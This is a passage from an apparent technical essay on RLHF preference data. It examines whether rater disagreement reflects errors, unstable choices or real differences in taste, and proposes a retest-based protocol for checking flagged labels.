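Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences and not from raters' errors. They estimate that factors such as length, complexity and underspecified prompts influence more than 75% of disagreements. The list makes this plausible, but it has no category for a rater who misread a reply or clicked on the wrong one (the last row refers to errors in the replies), so it cannot rule out a large share of rater error.

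The coding also lacks a comparison group. Nearly any two replies differ in length or layout, so a coder who looks for a reason for a disagreement will usually find one. If coders found the same differences just as often in pairs on which raters agreed, verbosity would explain much less than the table suggests. Coders could test this by coding both kinds of pair without knowing whether the raters had agreed.

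### Confident margins on contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues found that a small reward margin is not a warning that people disagree, even though the best margin for an evenly split pair under the Bradley-Terry formula is zero. They trained one reward model to predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores and measured the average gap between its scores for the two replies in held-out pairs. They also asked an AI judge to compare replies and recorded how often it named a winner.

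| Raters' judgments | Reward model's score gap, HelpSteer2 | AI judge names a winner, MultiPref | AI judge names a winner, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a preference | 1.57 | 73% | 65% |
| Agreed on a tie | 0.86 | 43% | 52% |
| Diverged | 1.22 | 74% | 57% |
| Diverged, with significant preferences on both sides | 1.34 | 76% | 65% |

When raters had significant and opposite preferences, the reward model's score gap between the two replies was much closer to its gap for pairs where raters agreed on a preference than to its gap for ties. The researchers then tested whether a small gap could identify the pairs raters disagreed on. Across six reward models that give each reply a single score, the AUC ranged from 0.44 to 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. Training on every individual label instead of the combined labels did not help, and on MultiPref it lowered the AUC from 0.46 to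 0.44. Models that predict a spread of scores did better, with AUCs of up to 0.65.

This is partly because of how developers combine labels. If they keep only the majority's choice, a pair that raters split three to one is treated the same as a unanimous pair in training. If they keep all four labels, the best margin for the split pair is log 3, or about 1.10, while the best margin for a unanimous pair has no upper limit. But a reward model scores new pairs by features it has learned to reward, rather than fitting each pair separately. A model that has learned to reward detail will score a long reply well above a short one, even if people disagree sharply about length. The margin probably depends mainly on how much the replies differ in such features, so near-identical replies get small margins and contested pairs can get large ones.

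This weakens the case against labels with strongly negative margins, such as the one on the pair about studying for a test. Zhang and colleagues' results show that a margin far from zero is not evidence that people agree. A margin near zero doesn't reliably identify contested pairs either, because it is more typical of ties.

Several of the studies in the previous section used AI judges to confirm errors, but these judges also favour one side when raters disagree. On pairs where raters split over whether the model should comply or refuse, an AI judge favoured the complying reply 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time.

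### Asking the same person twice

People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of replies to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. One reply used personal information about the participant and the other did not. Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

Participants preferred the same reply both times in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 74% for replies they had first called much better and 59% for those they had called slightly better. Slight preferences may be less stable because they are often close calls, but the samples are small enough that the difference could be due to chance. Participants could also call the replies about the same, so some of the 24 changes may have been shifts to a tie.

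If all the changes were reversals, these participants would be quite unstable. A rater who picks a usual favourite with probability q makes the same choice twice with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

which is 0.68 when q is 0.8. Two people with identical leanings would then also agree only 68% of the time. For a neighbour check, this means a disagreement rate of 32%, from which the formula for wrong labels would infer an error rate of 20%. Yet nobody would have misread anything, and nobody's taste would differ from anyone else's.

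Some groups of raters are more consistent than this. OpenAI's labellers agreed with each other 73% to 77% of the time. If repeat judgments are independent, people agree with themselves, on average, at least as often as they agree with each other, so these labellers must have agreed with themselves at least that often on average.

Repeated judgments make it possible to calculate how much disagreement reflects lasting differences between people. Let B be the rate at which two raters contradict each other on a pair, and W the rate at which one rater contradicts an earlier choice. If p is a rater's probability of choosing reply A, then

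$$B - W = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p)$$

where the variance is taken across raters. For example, if two raters disagree on 35% of pairs and one rater changes sides on 25%, lasting differences account for ten of the 35 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues report no repeated judgments for MultiPref or HelpSteer2, so nobody can make this calculation for their diverging pairs.

### Defending a choice they did not make

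Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether raters notice when someone swaps their choice. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF. After ten of these choices, a new page showed a single reply and asked the participant to justify choosing it. Six of these pages showed the reply the participant had selected, and four showed the other reply under a heading that falsely said they had selected it.

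Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four of theirs. In one case, the question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant had chosen an explanation involving the planet Venus, but then saw a reply that said Lucifer was itself a planet. The participant praised this reply as "specific and accurate".

Most justifications did not show a reversal as complete as the one in that example. AI raters sorted the justifications by content, and Wu reports that all classifications were checked manually.

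| Justification | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Objected to the swap | 18 | 9% |
| Fitted the reply originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Fitted the swapped reply | 42 | 21% |
| Too vague to tell | 71 | 35.5% |

Wu argues that the way researchers ask for preferences shapes the preferences they record, but the experiment supports a narrower conclusion. The swap came after the participant had chosen, so it did not test whether the same person would make the same choice again. Many participants apparently remembered why they had preferred the original reply, even though they did not object. Some may have noticed the swap and assumed it was a technical fault. About 40% showed some awareness of the swap, either during the task or in a questionnaire afterwards.

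The 42 justifications that fitted the swapped reply are the best evidence of weak preferences. They also show that people can give a plausible explanation for preferring a reply they rejected moments earlier, so a plausible explanation does not guarantee that a label reflects a considered choice.

Participants' original choices matched the HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, a rate even lower than the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers. This confirms that many of these pairs are hard to judge consistently, but distinguishing unstable choices from differences in taste would require a retest.

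### Answers without opinions

Since the 1960s, survey researchers have studied how people who have no opinion on a question often answer it anyway, and may give a different answer a few months later. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) call such answers "non-attitudes" and argue that preference data contain many of them. They distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems important.

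Some of the researchers' evidence comes from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored individual chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. The researchers found 683 cases where the same person rated nearly identical exchanges, and in 136 of these, or 20%, the scores differed by at least 15 points. In 44 of the 136, the exchanges were exactly the same. One person scored a standard reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

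The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. In one of the constructed preferences, the same person gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scores of 87 and 54. The researchers suggest that the answer seemed balanced one time and evasive the other. They attributed four cases to confusion about the task and one to a real but unsettled view.

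These proportions cover only cases the researchers selected for being inconsistent, so they do not show that most labels are meaningless. Four fifths of the near-identical exchanges received scores within 15 points of each other. A rater's scores can also change without changing which reply they prefer, as when they give two replies 80 and 60 one day and 60 and 40 the next.

Wording can have a large effect too. In another test, the researchers used harm ratings from 100 people on 150 prompts. One researcher picked out three pairs of prompts as equivalent, and 17% of the ratings within these pairs differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave a harm score of 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a more technically worded version. The 17% depends partly on the researcher's judgment of which prompts were equivalent, but it is hard to see what principle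 would justify a 100-point difference here.

### The 18.6% figure

Ghafouri and colleagues' most prominent result is that removing highly inconsistent raters changes the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of prompts. The details in the paper's appendix do not support reading this figure as a measure of the damage unstable raters cause, so it is a weaker argument for removing them than it may seem.

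The harm ratings come from Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, who asked people to rate prompts, not to compare replies. Nobody rated the same prompt twice. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore measured inconsistency by grouping prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and comparing the spread of a rater's scores within each theme with the spread in random groups of that rater's scores:

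$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance within the theme}}{\text{average variance in random groups of the same size}}$$

This ratio can make a careful rater look inconsistent. Suppose one rater scores every prompt about self-harm near 90 and every prompt about privacy near 20. This rater looks very consistent because the scores vary little within each theme. Another rater gives 10 to a question about recognising the signs of self-harm and 95 to a request for methods, and makes similar distinctions about privacy. The second rater applies a stable and sensible standard but gets a ratio near 1, the same as for random grouping. Li and colleagues deliberately wrote prompts ranging from benign to clearly harmful, so raters had good reason to give different scores within a theme.

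Ghafouri and colleagues split the raters at the median ratio and simulated majority votes among five raters at a time. Compared with votes drawn from all raters, votes from the more consistent half changed the classification of 17 prompts (11%), and votes from the less consistent half changed that of 11 prompts (7%). One gets close to 18.6% only by adding the two results. Removing the less consistent half of the raters therefore seems to have changed the classification of about one prompt in nine.

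The 13-point shift in average harm ratings that the paper also describes is the gap between the two halves. Removing the half with the lower ratings would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points. The dataset contains many borderline prompts by design, and a small shift can easily move these across the 50-point line that the researchers used to classify a prompt as harmful. The experiment shows that the choice of raters affects harm labels, but it doesn't show that the removed raters lacked real opinions.

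Li and colleagues interpret the disagreement in the same data as evidence of different values. Raters with more experience of online toxicity tended to give higher harm scores, and more educated raters lower ones. But demographic and psychological traits explained only 2.3% of the variance in the ratings, or 6.9% when the researchers included interactions between traits. These percentages understate how well traits explain disagreement, because the total variance includes differences between mild and extreme prompts that hardly anyone disputes. Still, a rater's background seems to be a poor predictor of how that person will judge a particular prompt. The remaining differences could come from individual values that the questionnaires missed, from instability, or from error.

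### Does a rater's mood affect the label?

A rater's judgments could also change over time with their state of mind. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that people who label distressing material for long periods may come to prefer replies that offer immediate emotional validation. The paper includes a plan for testing this hypothesis but no data from preference raters. Its evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation, where workers repeatedly view violent or abusive material.

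Their model shows why such an effect would matter if it exists. Suppose a fraction f of labels comes from raters in an altered state, which raises their probability of choosing the more validating reply by δ. The overall probability of choosing it then rises from p₀ to

$$\bar p = p_0 + f\delta$$

If 20% of labels are affected and δ is 0.15, the overall shift is three percentage points. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not remove the shift. For an evenly split pair, it would add about 0.12 to the reward margin. Further training could amplify this small advantage if it recurred across many conversations.

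Shared working conditions could also make labels less independent. In one of the paper's examples, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between raters in the same group. Their labels provide only as much information as those of 48 independent raters. The numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured this correlation for preference raters.

Testing whether strain makes raters disagree would require records of what they had recently seen, or an experiment that varied their working conditions. The pilot study that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose would check only whether their measures of emotional language work reliably on openly available models. Strain is not yet an established cause of disagreement, but the possibility is a reason to record when and under what conditions people label.

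### How much of the disagreement is signal?

The evidence suggests that disagreement often contains information, but it does not support a single figure for how much. In the diverging pairs that Zhang and colleagues coded, verbosity alone contributed to 38% of MultiPref cases and 44% of HelpSteer2 cases. Underspecified prompts contributed to about a fifth of the cases in each dataset, and errors in a reply contributed to 14% and 24%, respectively. If each percentage comes from the 50 pairs that the researchers coded per dataset, the true error shares could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 26% in MultiPref and from 14% to 37% in HelpSteer2.

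These shares cannot be added to give a total for taste, because the percentages in each column sum to just over 160%, which means the average pair has about 1.6 causes. Any of these causes can also overlap with instability. A rater may prefer the short answer about necklaces when tired and the long one when curious, and the coder will record "verbosity" either way. The 32% of choices that changed in the retest cannot be used to estimate how much of the disagreement here comes from instability, because they come from ten people judging a different kind of reply.

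Disagreement over an underspecified prompt is particularly hard to classify. The two readings of the PostgreSQL request may reflect lasting differences in what people want from a role-play, or raters may have been guessing what an unknown user meant. If they were guessing, one more sentence from the user could resolve the disagreement. The labels would still be useful as a sign that the model should perhaps have asked a question, but a developer would learn little from them about the raters' values.

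Unclear instructions can have a similar effect. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each rater may answer consistently, so the two will look like people with stable and opposite preferences. Yet they might agree completely if the instructions specified which quality to judge.

Researchers who treat disagreement as noise can argue that a rater may have a reason for a preference and still be wrong about a fact. This is a stronger argument than pointing to careless clicks. In one HelpSteer2 pair, a user asked for an algorithm to find a generator of a group in number theory, and one reply recommended the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers instead. A rater might sincerely prefer this reply because it is clear and direct, and choose it again a week later, without noticing a mistake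 that an expert could point out.

Disagreements listed under other causes can also involve such mistakes. One MultiPref user asked, with odd spelling, for three times nine minus seven. One reply said the expression was impossible to evaluate, and the other tried to interpret it. Zhang and colleagues use the pair to illustrate disagreement about a model's capabilities, but the expression equals 20, so a rater who believed the first reply was mistaken. Facts may therefore matter in more disagreements than the 14% and 24% attributed to errors.

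Kraus and Kroll place a middle category between tasks with one right answer and judgments that depend on personal beliefs. It covers patterns that guidelines can define but that still leave room for doubt. A single preference label can involve all three. When raters compare two explanations of the Electoral College, they may consider whether each gives the correct number of electors, how clear it is and whether they like its tone. The number of electors can be checked even if the choice as a whole has no right answer.

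Finding a factual error does not always settle which reply is better. If one explanation gives the wrong number of electors, a rater who preferred it without noticing the error might withdraw the label after seeing the correct figure. Another rater might know the figure is wrong and still prefer that explanation because the more accurate one is too confusing for a beginner to follow.

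## Telling a wrong label from a contested one

Suppose a developer has 1,000 very similar preference pairs, each labelled by a different rater, and 700 of the labels favour reply A while 300 favour reply B. The split could have several causes. Every rater may prefer A but pick B by mistake 30% of the time, in which case the 300 labels for B are wrong. Or 70% of raters may firmly prefer A and 30% firmly prefer B, with no mistakes, and the 300 labels would then record a real minority preference. Or every rater may be torn and pick A with probability 0.7 on any given day, which would make the labels close calls that could have gone the other way.

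A neighbour check cannot separate these explanations. Under all of them, two neighbouring labels conflict with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%, so the noise-rate formula gives an error rate of 30%. Asking more people doesn't help either, because if ten new raters each judge a pair once, the number who choose A averages seven and varies by the same amount whichever explanation is true.

The explanations differ in how often the same person would repeat their choice when judging a pair again. A rater who picks A with probability p repeats their choice with probability p² + (1 − p)². Raters who slip or are torn all have a p of 0.7, so they repeat their choice 58% of the time. In a split population, p is 1 for some raters and 0 for the others, so everyone repeats their choice.

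| Explanation for the 70/30 labels | Two different raters agree | The same rater agrees on a retest |
|---|---|---|
| Raters slip | 58% | 58% |
| Raters are split | 58% | 100% |
| Raters are torn | 58% | 58% |

A retest can therefore reveal lasting disagreement, but it can't distinguish slips from close calls. Even a hundred retests wouldn't help, because a rater who prefers A but slips 30% of the time and a rater who leans 70% towards A produce the same pattern of choices. Telling them apart requires other evidence, such as the rater's reasons or a check of the facts.

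### What a retest measures

A rater who gives the same answer twice may still be wrong. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, adapt a model from survey research that makes this clear. They write the label that rater i gives to item j on occasion t as

$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

where μ is the item's true label, β is error that comes from the item's difficulty, ρ is a lasting tendency of the rater, and σ is noise that changes from one occasion to the next. Asking the same rater about the same item again changes only σ. In one of their illustrations, a rater without medical expertise marks a true claim about vitamin D and bone fractures as false, and does so again on the second trial. A retest would count this as a stable view.

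Chew and colleagues also describe a version of the model in which each rater has their own true label. A rater with a lasting mistaken belief about a shared true label would repeat their label on a retest, and so would a rater whose own true label differs from other raters'. For preference pairs, a retest rate near 100% therefore rules out carelessness and indecision but leaves open whether the minority has different tastes or a mistaken belief.

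Memory can make slips and indecision look like lasting disagreement. If raters who slip or are torn remember half of their earlier answers and repeat them, they will agree with themselves 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.58 = 79% of the time. The same rater then changes sides on only 21% of pairs, while two different raters still disagree on 42%. The difference between these rates normally measures lasting disagreement, so half of the conflict would be wrongly attributed to stable preferences.

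Adding a delay and hiding the earlier choice both reduce this effect. The retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did both, but its delay was only three days, so its 68% agreement may be somewhat too high. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) uses two more safeguards. Its raters scored how similar two replies were, and later saw some pairs again with the replies in reverse order. They gave the same overall score in 16 of 24 cases. They also scored some pairs of identical replies and gave the maximum score in 46 of 48 judgments, which suggests that they were paying attention.

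The design used for similarity scores carries over to preferences. Reversing the order of the replies when a pair is repeated matters even more here, because a careless rater who always clicks on the left-hand reply would otherwise look perfectly consistent. Identical replies make a poor attention check when raters must choose one, since either choice is fine. Pairing a reply with an answer to a different question would work better.

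### Why neighbours cannot replace repeated raters

Neighbour checks use the labels of similar pairs in place of repeated labels for one pair. The noise estimates of Zhu and colleagues rely on clusterability, the assumption that similar pairs share one true label. A contested pair has no single true label, so its estimated flip rate has no meaning as an error rate. If 30% of the population prefers the other response, for example, a flip rate of 30% is the size of that minority.

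The method also cannot detect when this happens. It counts how often a pair and its two nearest neighbours have the same label. In the 70/30 example, all three labels favour A with probability 0.7³, or 34%, whether raters make mistakes, disagree with each other or are individually undecided. The counts therefore fit the assumption of a single true label perfectly, even when that assumption is false.

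Neighbouring pairs can also have conflicting labels even when raters agree on every pair. Suppose the representation groups together two kinds of pair, 70% in which A is plainly better and 30% in which B is. The labels in this neighbourhood are again split 70/30, but two people who judge the same pair will always agree. A second label for the same pair can therefore reveal that the representation is at fault, which adding more neighbours cannot do.

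If the dataset records who labelled each pair, a developer can get a rough substitute for a retest without collecting new labels, by comparing neighbouring pairs labelled by the same rater with neighbouring pairs labelled by different raters. In a split population with good neighbours, a rater's own labels always agree, while labels from different raters agree 58% of the time. If raters make random mistakes or are undecided, both rates are 58%. Raters are less likely to repeat a remembered answer than in a retest, because the pairs are not identical. The comparison needs raters who labelled several pairs in the same region, and it can't distinguish a rater who consistently misunderstood the instructions from one with an unusual preference.

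### What comparisons can recover

Recent theory supports the view that single labels are not enough. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) examines what information about preferences such data contains. For each prompt and pair of replies, it contains only the probability that one reply beats the other. That probability is 0.7 under all three explanations, so a reward model cannot learn which is true from such labels, however many it gets.

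They also prove when the Bradley-Terry formula can represent these probabilities exactly. Each reply y to a prompt x must have a positive number h(x, y) such that the odds of one reply beating another are the ratio of their numbers:

$$\frac{P(y \text{ beats } y')}{P(y' \text{ beats } y)} = \frac{h(x,y)}{h(x,y')}$$

A split population can easily break this condition. Suppose 70% of raters rank three replies A, B, C and the other 30% rank them C, B, A. Then 70% prefer A to B, B to C, and A to C. But under the formula, odds of 7 to 3 for A over B and for B over C imply odds of 49 to 9 for A over C, a probability of 84%.

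Pukdee and colleagues prove that training then settles on the probabilities closest to the raters' choices that the formula allows, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two distributions. With equal numbers of the three comparisons, a reward model would predict about 64% for A over B, 64% for B over C and 76% for A over C. None of these matches what raters did, and more data would not correct the mismatch. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, the average error in the predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points when the formula could represent the data and 6.6 points when it could not.

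When the formula does fit, their bounds on a reward model's accuracy depend on how far apart the true scores are and on connectivity, which measures how well the training comparisons cover the differences that matter at test time. A dataset full of close calls is hard to learn from because the true scores are close together.

Repeated comparisons add information that single ones lack. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) study how to rank language models by their average utility across users and tasks when users differ. They assume that a user picks model m over model m′ with probability σ(βL). Here L is the difference in utility to that user, between −1 and 1, and β is a known constant that sets how reliably people choose the option they like better.

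Under this model, most comparisons can favor the option with lower average utility. Suppose β is 4, model A is worth 0.3 more than model B to 70% of users, and B is worth 0.9 more than A to the other 30%. A wins about 55% of comparisons, although B's average utility is 0.06 higher. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, had already shown that one comparison per user can be too little to find the better option, even with unlimited users. They also showed that RLHF can fall short of the best achievable average utility by a factor that grows exponentially with β, or is even unbounded, depending on how developers choose the pairs to compare.

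Aiyer and Shao prove how many times each user must repeat a comparison. Let ε be the smallest gap in average utility that the ranking has to get right. For a fixed β and any permitted failure rate below one half, the number of repeats that the best method needs is

$$d^*(\varepsilon) = \Theta\!\left(\log \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

which means that it grows in proportion to log(1/ε), up to constant factors. Halving the gap therefore adds a roughly fixed number of repeats. The obvious method, which estimates each user's utilities within the permitted range and averages them, needs at least on the order of 1/ε² repeats, so halving the gap quadruples the requirement. It does badly because estimates cut off at the edge of the range are biased, and averaging over more users does not remove the bias. The number of users and tasks to sample still has to grow at least as fast as 1/ε² in all of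 their guarantees.

One of the better methods varies the number of repeats at random. It keeps the logarithmic limit but usually stops early, and in simulations it needed an average of between 1 and 2.24 comparisons per user and task. This is encouraging for anyone planning retests, because repeats are scarce in practice. One early release of data from LM Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users.

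The proof that fewer repeats cannot suffice also explains the retest calculation. With d repeats per rater, the data determine only the averages of p, p², …, pᵈ. The average of p is 0.7 in all three cases. The average of p² is 0.7 if raters are split and 0.49 if they slip or are torn, so two judgments per rater are enough to detect the split. But two judgments cannot distinguish some other populations. The retest rate is 66% if half the raters pick A 50% of the time and half pick it 90% of the time, and also if 31% of raters always pick A and the rest pick it 57% of the time. A third judgment per rater would distinguish these two populations.

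The theory is a limited guide to bad labels. It assumes that inconsistent choices reflect a weak preference, so a rater who strongly prefers A but often misclicks would appear nearly indifferent. It also assumes that repeated choices are independent, which is doubtful because raters may remember their earlier choices.

### Asking raters for reasons

Repeated choices cannot distinguish slips from close calls, so researchers have tried asking raters to explain their labels and then reconsider them. *VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) did this for natural-language inference, in which an annotator reads two statements and decides whether the second is true, false, or neither, given the first. Its definition of an error is close to the idea that a wrong label is one the rater would withdraw, though its results do not come from preference data.

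Four annotators labelled 500 items from a collection already known for disagreement. They could give an item more than one label and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label, producing 1,933 explanations. At least a month later, each annotator saw everyone's labels and explanations without names and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label, producing 7,732 judgments. The researchers counted a label as an error if none of the annotators who had given it still accepted their own explanation.

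In one item, the first statement was that a newspaper price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the second was that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator marked the second statement as true, but later all the annotators, including that one, rejected the explanation for this label. Another marked it as false because the price was 5 or 6 cents. That annotator later withdrew the label, although two colleagues still found the explanation reasonable. The remaining label was "neither", because the first statement doesn't give a maximum price.

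Annotators upheld 89% of their own explanations. Of the 878 different labels the items had received, 129 (15%) were errors by this definition. Without those errors, the items still had an average of 1.5 different labels each, so some disagreement remained.

The researchers then tested how well various methods ranked the 878 labels from most to least suspicious. They measured average precision, which is 100% if every error ranks above every correct label.

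| How the labels were ranked | Average precision | Errors in the top 100 | Average precision when used to break ties in the annotators' label counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 14.7% | 15 | |
| Metadata Archaeology | 17.7% | 18 | 44.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 17.6% | 21 | 37.6% |
| Datamaps | 22.8% | 24 | 50.4% |
| GPT-4 | 31.3% | 46 | 47.4% |
| How many of 100 crowd workers chose the label | 32.5% | 35 | 49.8% |
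| How many of the four annotators chose the label | 40.8% | 42 | 40.8% |
| How many approvals it got from other annotators | 46.5% | 47 | 47.8% |

Datamaps averages the probability a model gives to a label over training, much as one might average a reward margin. Metadata Archaeology compares each label's loss curve during training with the loss curves of known errors. Neither method did much better than chance. GPT-4, which also read the explanations, found almost as many errors in its top 100 as the best human method. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the remaining gap is weak evidence about current models.

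Simple label counts do well partly because of how an error is defined. A label counts as an error only if every annotator who chose it later rejects their own explanation for it, so a label with one supporter needs one change of mind and a label chosen by all four annotators needs four. Suppose each annotator independently rejects 11% of their own explanations. A label with one supporter would then be an error 11% of the time, and a label with two supporters only about 1% of the time, even if the explanations were equally good. The result is therefore weak evidence that unpopular labels are mistakes.

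The false alarms are more relevant to preference data. Of the labels in GPT-4's top 100, 46 were errors and at most 11 were the only valid answer to their item. The remaining labels, at least 43, were valid but belonged to items with more than one valid answer. The best available detector thus flagged legitimate minority answers about as often as errors.

The researchers got the highest average precision, 50.4%, when they sorted labels by how many annotators had chosen them and used Datamaps only to break ties. For preference pairs, the equivalent would be to collect a few labels per pair and use the reward margin to decide which of the equally disputed pairs to read first.

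Later work has tried to reduce the human effort. *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) had four language models write explanations for the same 500 items and then score how well each explanation supported its label. A label counts as an error if all of its explanations score below a threshold. Removing these errors from the training data brought models closer to human label distributions than removing the errors that people had identified.

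That improvement is useful for training, but it doesn't measure whether the labels were mistakes. The models could write an explanation for nearly any label, covering 2.87 to 3 of the three possible labels per item, compared with 1.76 for the annotators. Their scores also depended on what else they saw. For example, one model gave its explanations an average validity of 0.80 when it scored them one at a time and 0.50 when it saw them side by side. The explanations also don't come from a human rater who could say that the label was a mistake.

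Asking raters for their reasons will probably settle fewer cases for preferences than for inference. A rater who chose a reply because it was shorter will nearly always stand by that reason a month later, as they should if the preference is real. A review can catch a misread prompt, a missed factual error or a wrong click, but it can also miss some of these because people will defend a choice they never made, as they did with Wu's swapped replies. The review works best after a blind retest, so that the rater has chosen again before seeing anyone's arguments.

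### A checking protocol for 10,000 pairs

A small team could carry out a check that combines these methods. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 preference pairs with one label each, and a detector has flagged 1,000 of them.

1. Draw 300 flagged and 300 unflagged pairs at random. Mix them, and hide both the flags and the recorded labels from everyone who judges them.
2. Have three new raters judge each pair. They choose a reply or say that the two are equal, mark the preference as slight or strong, and give a one-sentence reason.
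3. Have someone with the relevant knowledge check the factual claims in both replies.
4. Treat a pair as disputed if any new rater preferred the rejected reply or the check found an error that bears on the choice. At least a month after each rater's first judgment, ask the original rater and one new rater who disagreed to judge the disputed pair again, with the replies in reverse order.
5. Show both of them all the reasons and the results of the fact check, and ask whether they still stand by their choice.

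Hiding the flags matters because reviewers who know a label is suspect may reject it too readily. Peters, Hashemi and Rae (2023) warn of this in *Generalizable Error Modeling for Search Relevance Data Annotation Tasks*, a study of search ratings at Apple. They also note that checking only suspicious labels makes the overall error rate look far too high.

The time estimates below are based on Weber-Genzel and colleagues, whose annotators each spent about 26 hours on 500 items with explanations, or about three minutes per item. In the second round, they spent about half a minute on each explanation. The budget assumes that 210 of the flagged pairs and 120 of the unflagged ones turn out to be disputed.

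| Task | Number | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| New judgments with reasons | 1,800 | 3 | 90 |
| Fact checks | 600 | 5 | 50 |
| Retests of two raters per disputed pair | 660 | 3 | 33 |
| Reviews of the reasons by the same raters | 660 | 2 | 22 |
| Total | | | 195 |

Collecting three new judgments for every pair in the dataset would take 1,500 hours and would still not distinguish a contested pair from a close call.

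The table below sorts the sampled pairs. Its rows are in order of priority, so a pair with a factual mistake is classified by that mistake even if other rows also apply.

| What the raters do | What the reasons and facts show | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The original rater withdraws the label after the fact check, even if it had been stable or popular | The choice depended on a factual mistake | Wrong label |
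| The original rater switches to a strong preference for the other reply | The rater calls the first choice a slip or a misreading | Wrong label |
| Either rater switches sides or calls the replies equal, and preferences are mostly slight | Nobody can name a difference that matters much | Close call |
| The original rater and the dissenting rater both repeat their choices | Both stand by their reasons and accept the same facts | Contested pair |
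| The new raters agree with the recorded label, or those who disagreed withdraw | The reasons hold up | Sound label |
| Anything else, including an original rater who cannot be reached | The evidence conflicts or is missing | Unresolved |

When both sides stand by their choices on a pair, their reasons still need to be checked. If the reasons show that the two sides understood the instructions differently, the pair should remain unresolved until someone has tried clearer instructions.

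Individual verdicts will sometimes be wrong because an undecided rater can repeat a choice by chance. If everyone picks A with probability 0.7, the rater who first picked B will pick it again 30% of the time, and the rater who first picked A will pick it again 70% of the time. Both will repeat their choices in 21% of cases, and the pair may then look contested. Retesting the seemingly contested pairs once more would reduce this to about 4%. If the budget does not allow this, overall agreement rates are more reliable than the verdict on any one pair.

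If the original raters have left, new raters can judge the pairs twice. That would show how much of the disagreement is lasting, but not whether a particular recorded label was a slip. Records from the original labelling may help a little. Peters and colleagues predicted errors from features such as a rater's recent error rate and time spent on the task. They estimated that checking the riskiest labels first would find 80% of the errors in music-search ratings with about 3,000 checks instead of 5,000. Those ratings had detailed guidelines and expert answers, whereas in preference data a "recent error rate" could reflect a rater's unusual tastes, so time spent is a safer clue.

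Suppose the 600 pairs sort as follows, with none unresolved.

| Verdict | 300 flagged pairs | 300 unflagged pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | 90 | 12 |
| Close call | 60 | 60 |
| Contested pair | 45 | 30 |
| Sound label | 105 | 198 |

Precision comes directly from the flagged sample. The share of flagged labels that are wrong is 90/300, or 30%. Recall again depends on the true sizes of the two groups:

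$$\text{wrong labels among flagged pairs} = 1{,}000 \times \tfrac{90}{300} = 300$$
$$\text{wrong labels among unflagged pairs} = 9{,}000 \times \tfrac{12}{300} = 360$$
$$\text{recall} = \frac{300}{300 + 360} = 45\%$$

With 12 wrong labels in 300 unflagged pairs, the true rate of wrong labels among unflagged pairs could plausibly be from 2.3% to 6.9%, which puts recall between about 33% and 59%. The precision estimate is accurate to within about five percentage points, so a team that cares about recall would do better to take more of its sample from the unflagged pairs.

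By the same calculation, the dataset would contain about 1,050 contested pairs, of which the detector flagged 150, or 14%. The detector misses most contested pairs because their recorded label matches the majority's choice. A developer who looked for disagreement only among the flagged pairs would therefore see mainly labels that match the minority's choice, and would miss most of the pairs people disagree on.

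### Directing human effort

The protocol samples at random to measure how reliable the detector is. Once a team knows that, it can spend the rest of its budget where new labels are likely to change the most. *RLTHF* describes a way to do this when an AI judge supplies the first labels. The researchers had GPT-4o label every pair, trained a reward model on those labels and sorted the pairs by reward margin. They kept the labels with high margins, reversed those with the most negative margins without human review, and sent some of the low-margin pairs in between to human annotators. Then they trained a new reward model on the improved labels and repeated the process.

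On HH-RLHF, this raised agreement with the reference labels on a test set from 74.7% to 89.6%, using human labels for 6% of the data. On a dataset of summaries, agreement rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels for 7%. Human labels for the same number of randomly chosen pairs helped very little. But selection alone was not enough. In a test on HH-RLHF with a weaker AI judge, accuracy after five rounds was 87.7% with the full method, but only 75.8% when the researchers counted each human label once instead of four times and kept the additional doubtful AI labels that the full method leaves out.

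Both the "human" labels and the reference labels in these experiments were made by taking the original labels and reversing any that conflicted with a reward model. This removed minority preferences that went against the model. No new people labelled the data, and the savings would probably be smaller with real annotators, who would disagree with each other on many of the selected pairs.

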